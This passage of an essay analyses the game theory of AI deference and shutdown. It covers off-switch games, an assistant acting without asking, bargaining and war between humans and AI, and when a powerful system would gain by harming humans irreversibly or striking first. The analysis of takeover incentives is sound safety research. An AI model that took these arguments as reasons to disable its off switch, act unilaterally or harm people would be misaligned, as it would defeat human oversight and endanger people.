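People make mistakes, however. If the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting as long as the human is wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. If the robot is instead 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the robot defers only if the human is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. A robot that was certain the action was good would defer only to someone who never made a mistake.

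When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(overruled)

The slope measures how quickly the chance that the human allows the action rises with the action's value, and P(overruled) is the chance that the human rejects the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes deferring more attractive to the robot if the human tends to choose what is good. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the child doesn't.

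*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reports that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. Uncertainty isn't always enough, however, and making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it much less useful.

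A robot can also have good reason not to defer because it knows something that the human does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant with a program for deleting files. The program works with either the old or the new version of the human's operating system. The assistant knows which version the program suits, and only the human knows which version is installed. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

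| Installed version | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should say yes only on the new version, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-version programs without asking and asks only about new-version ones. The best policy therefore has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though it and the human want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

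Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can sometimes make the assistant defer less. A powerful system would often be better informed than the human, so it would have less to learn from the human's decision about whether to switch it off.

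Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why an uncertain AI might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another way to learn our preferences might disable its off switch, learn them that way and then decide for itself.

The inability to compute long-run outcomes further weakens the case for deference. If humans cannot compute them either, their use of the switch gives the robot no information about which action is better in the long run. If the human in the first example guessed at random, waiting would be worth 1, less than the 2 from acting. Deferring would still make sense on questions that people can answer, such as whether they want to be killed. But those answers matter to the robot only because of its goal, and a system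 that harms humans for its own ends does not have that goal.

### Partners that respond

Whether a powerful system benefits from cooperating also depends on what humans do in return, and that can be impossible to compute in advance too. Vicki Knoblauch showed in 1994 that in an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best reply. In 1996 John Nachbar and William Zame extended this result to a wide class of games with discounted payoffs.

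This can happen in a simplified example where a partner sets an endless series of tests based on a numbered list of all programs. In test *n*, the player picks 0 or 1, and the partner starts running program *n* with *n* as its input. The partner punishes the player if the program ever outputs the digit that the player picked. A perfect player would always avoid punishment, but a player that is itself a program can't. It appears on the list, and in the test with its own number, it picks the same digit that its program outputs.

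These results don't rule out nearly perfect replies. A player that discounts the future can simulate the partner for enough rounds and ignore later ones, as in the earlier planning problems. The theorem would also matter only if humans behaved like this unusual partner, and they have more practical ways of being hard to predict.

Limits on memory can make cooperation easier. Suppose two players play a game of four rounds, in which each gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both players have unlimited memory and know when the game will end, they reason back from the last round, betray each other in every round and get 4 points each in total.

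Now suppose each player is a machine with only two internal states. Its state determines its move, and its next state depends on its current state and the other player's move. One such machine plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Against this machine, the best plan would be to cooperate in the first three rounds and betray in the last, for 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 13 points.

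A two-state machine cannot wait until the last round to betray, because it has too few states to count the rounds. If it cooperates in the first two rounds, it has stayed in its cooperating state after its partner cooperated, and it will do the same every time its partner cooperates again. It can either betray earlier, which earns at most 11 points, or cooperate throughout and earn 12. If both machines play tit for tat, neither can do better by switching to another two-state machine, so both get 12 points instead of 4.

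In longer games, cooperation can survive even if the machines have more than enough states to count the rounds. Abraham Neyman's idea, from 1985, was to make the players begin with a long, complicated pattern of moves that each must follow exactly. This uses up the spare states, leaving too few to count the rounds. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed in 1994 that cooperation can survive until the number of states becomes exponential in the number of rounds, when betrayal becomes the only equilibrium.

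A computer needs little memory to reach that number of states. Each extra bit doubles the number, so the bits required grow only in proportion to the number of rounds. Limited memory might keep very simple programs cooperating for a hundred rounds, but a powerful AI could easily count to the last round.

Uncertainty about when the game will end is a more promising reason to cooperate. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that each player answers a betrayal by betraying forever. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and betraying is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore worth at least as much as betraying if δ is at least one third, even for players with perfect memories.

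That reason holds only if the victim can respond. If the system harms humans irreversibly, nobody is left to punish it. Let *b* be the system's payoff in each later round on its own. Harming humans is then worth 4 + δ*b*/(1 − δ). When *b* is 2.5, cooperating is at least as good only if δ is at least two thirds. When *b* is 3 or more, harming humans is better however long the relationship might have lasted. A weak system that depends on humans for electricity may have a low *b*, but *b* rises as the system learns to do without them.

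### Bargaining with a stronger party

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein examines what happens when humans can still fight back. He uses a standard model from the study of war, in which two sides compete for a pot of resources. War destroys some of the pot and gives the rest to the winner. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 of the pot leaves both sides better off than war, so two rational sides with the same information should be able to avoid it.

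Uncertainty can destroy this room for agreement. If each side believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and no division of the pot can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs because they would have no earlier wars to learn from, AI abilities are hard to measure, the two sides might interpret the same evidence differently, and either might bluff. Two sides unsure of each other's strength can both choose to fight, whereas the hopeful conclusion assumes that a system unsure of the outcome will hold back.

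Even with perfect information, humans and an AI may fight if one side is growing stronger. Suppose the present pot is worth 1 and the future pot is worth 10, fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 90 per cent. Humans can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 11 = 4.4 from fighting now. If they wait, the AI could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the future pot by fighting, so humans can expect at most 0.28 of it from any later deal. Even if the AI gives them the entire present pot, they get at most 1 + 0.28 × 10 = 3.8. Humans therefore have a reason to attack early, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first.

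The AI could avoid this by promising not to use its future strength, but humans would need a way to enforce the promise. Goldstein points out that accepting an off switch is itself a transfer of power, because it weakens the AI in every later negotiation. Agreements about such transfers are hard to reach. A system that doubts its own goal might accept the switch gladly, but one that knows its goal conflicts with ours would see it as a concession.

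Tit for tat may fail too, because it requires each side to have something comparable to protect. Armies may spare enemy cities partly to keep their own from being bombed. Goldstein notes that AIs may have no cities or civilians, and that their computers may be inside human cities. His proposals include giving AIs their own territory and granting them property rights so they can trade with us. Trade gives both sides more to lose by fighting, so a system has a reason to cooperate whether or not it can compute the far future.

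Goldstein limits the analysis to AIs with roughly human levels of power. The losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, which is why people do not bargain with the ants whose hills they step on. If an AI would win a war with probability 0.999, and the war would destroy a thousandth of the resources at stake, the AI could expect about 0.998 of those resources from fighting. Humans could then keep at most about 0.002 by bargaining.

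A share of 0.002 would still be far more than humans need to survive. By Turchin's estimate, keeping everyone alive on a space station would take less than a hundred-billionth of the material in the inner solar system. But humans could not enforce the agreement. The system would keep it only while the expected loss from harming them, including any chance of losing something valuable, exceeded the small gain. Turchin accepts that the argument compares "two very small quantities", and a system that could not compute long-run outcomes might not know which was larger.
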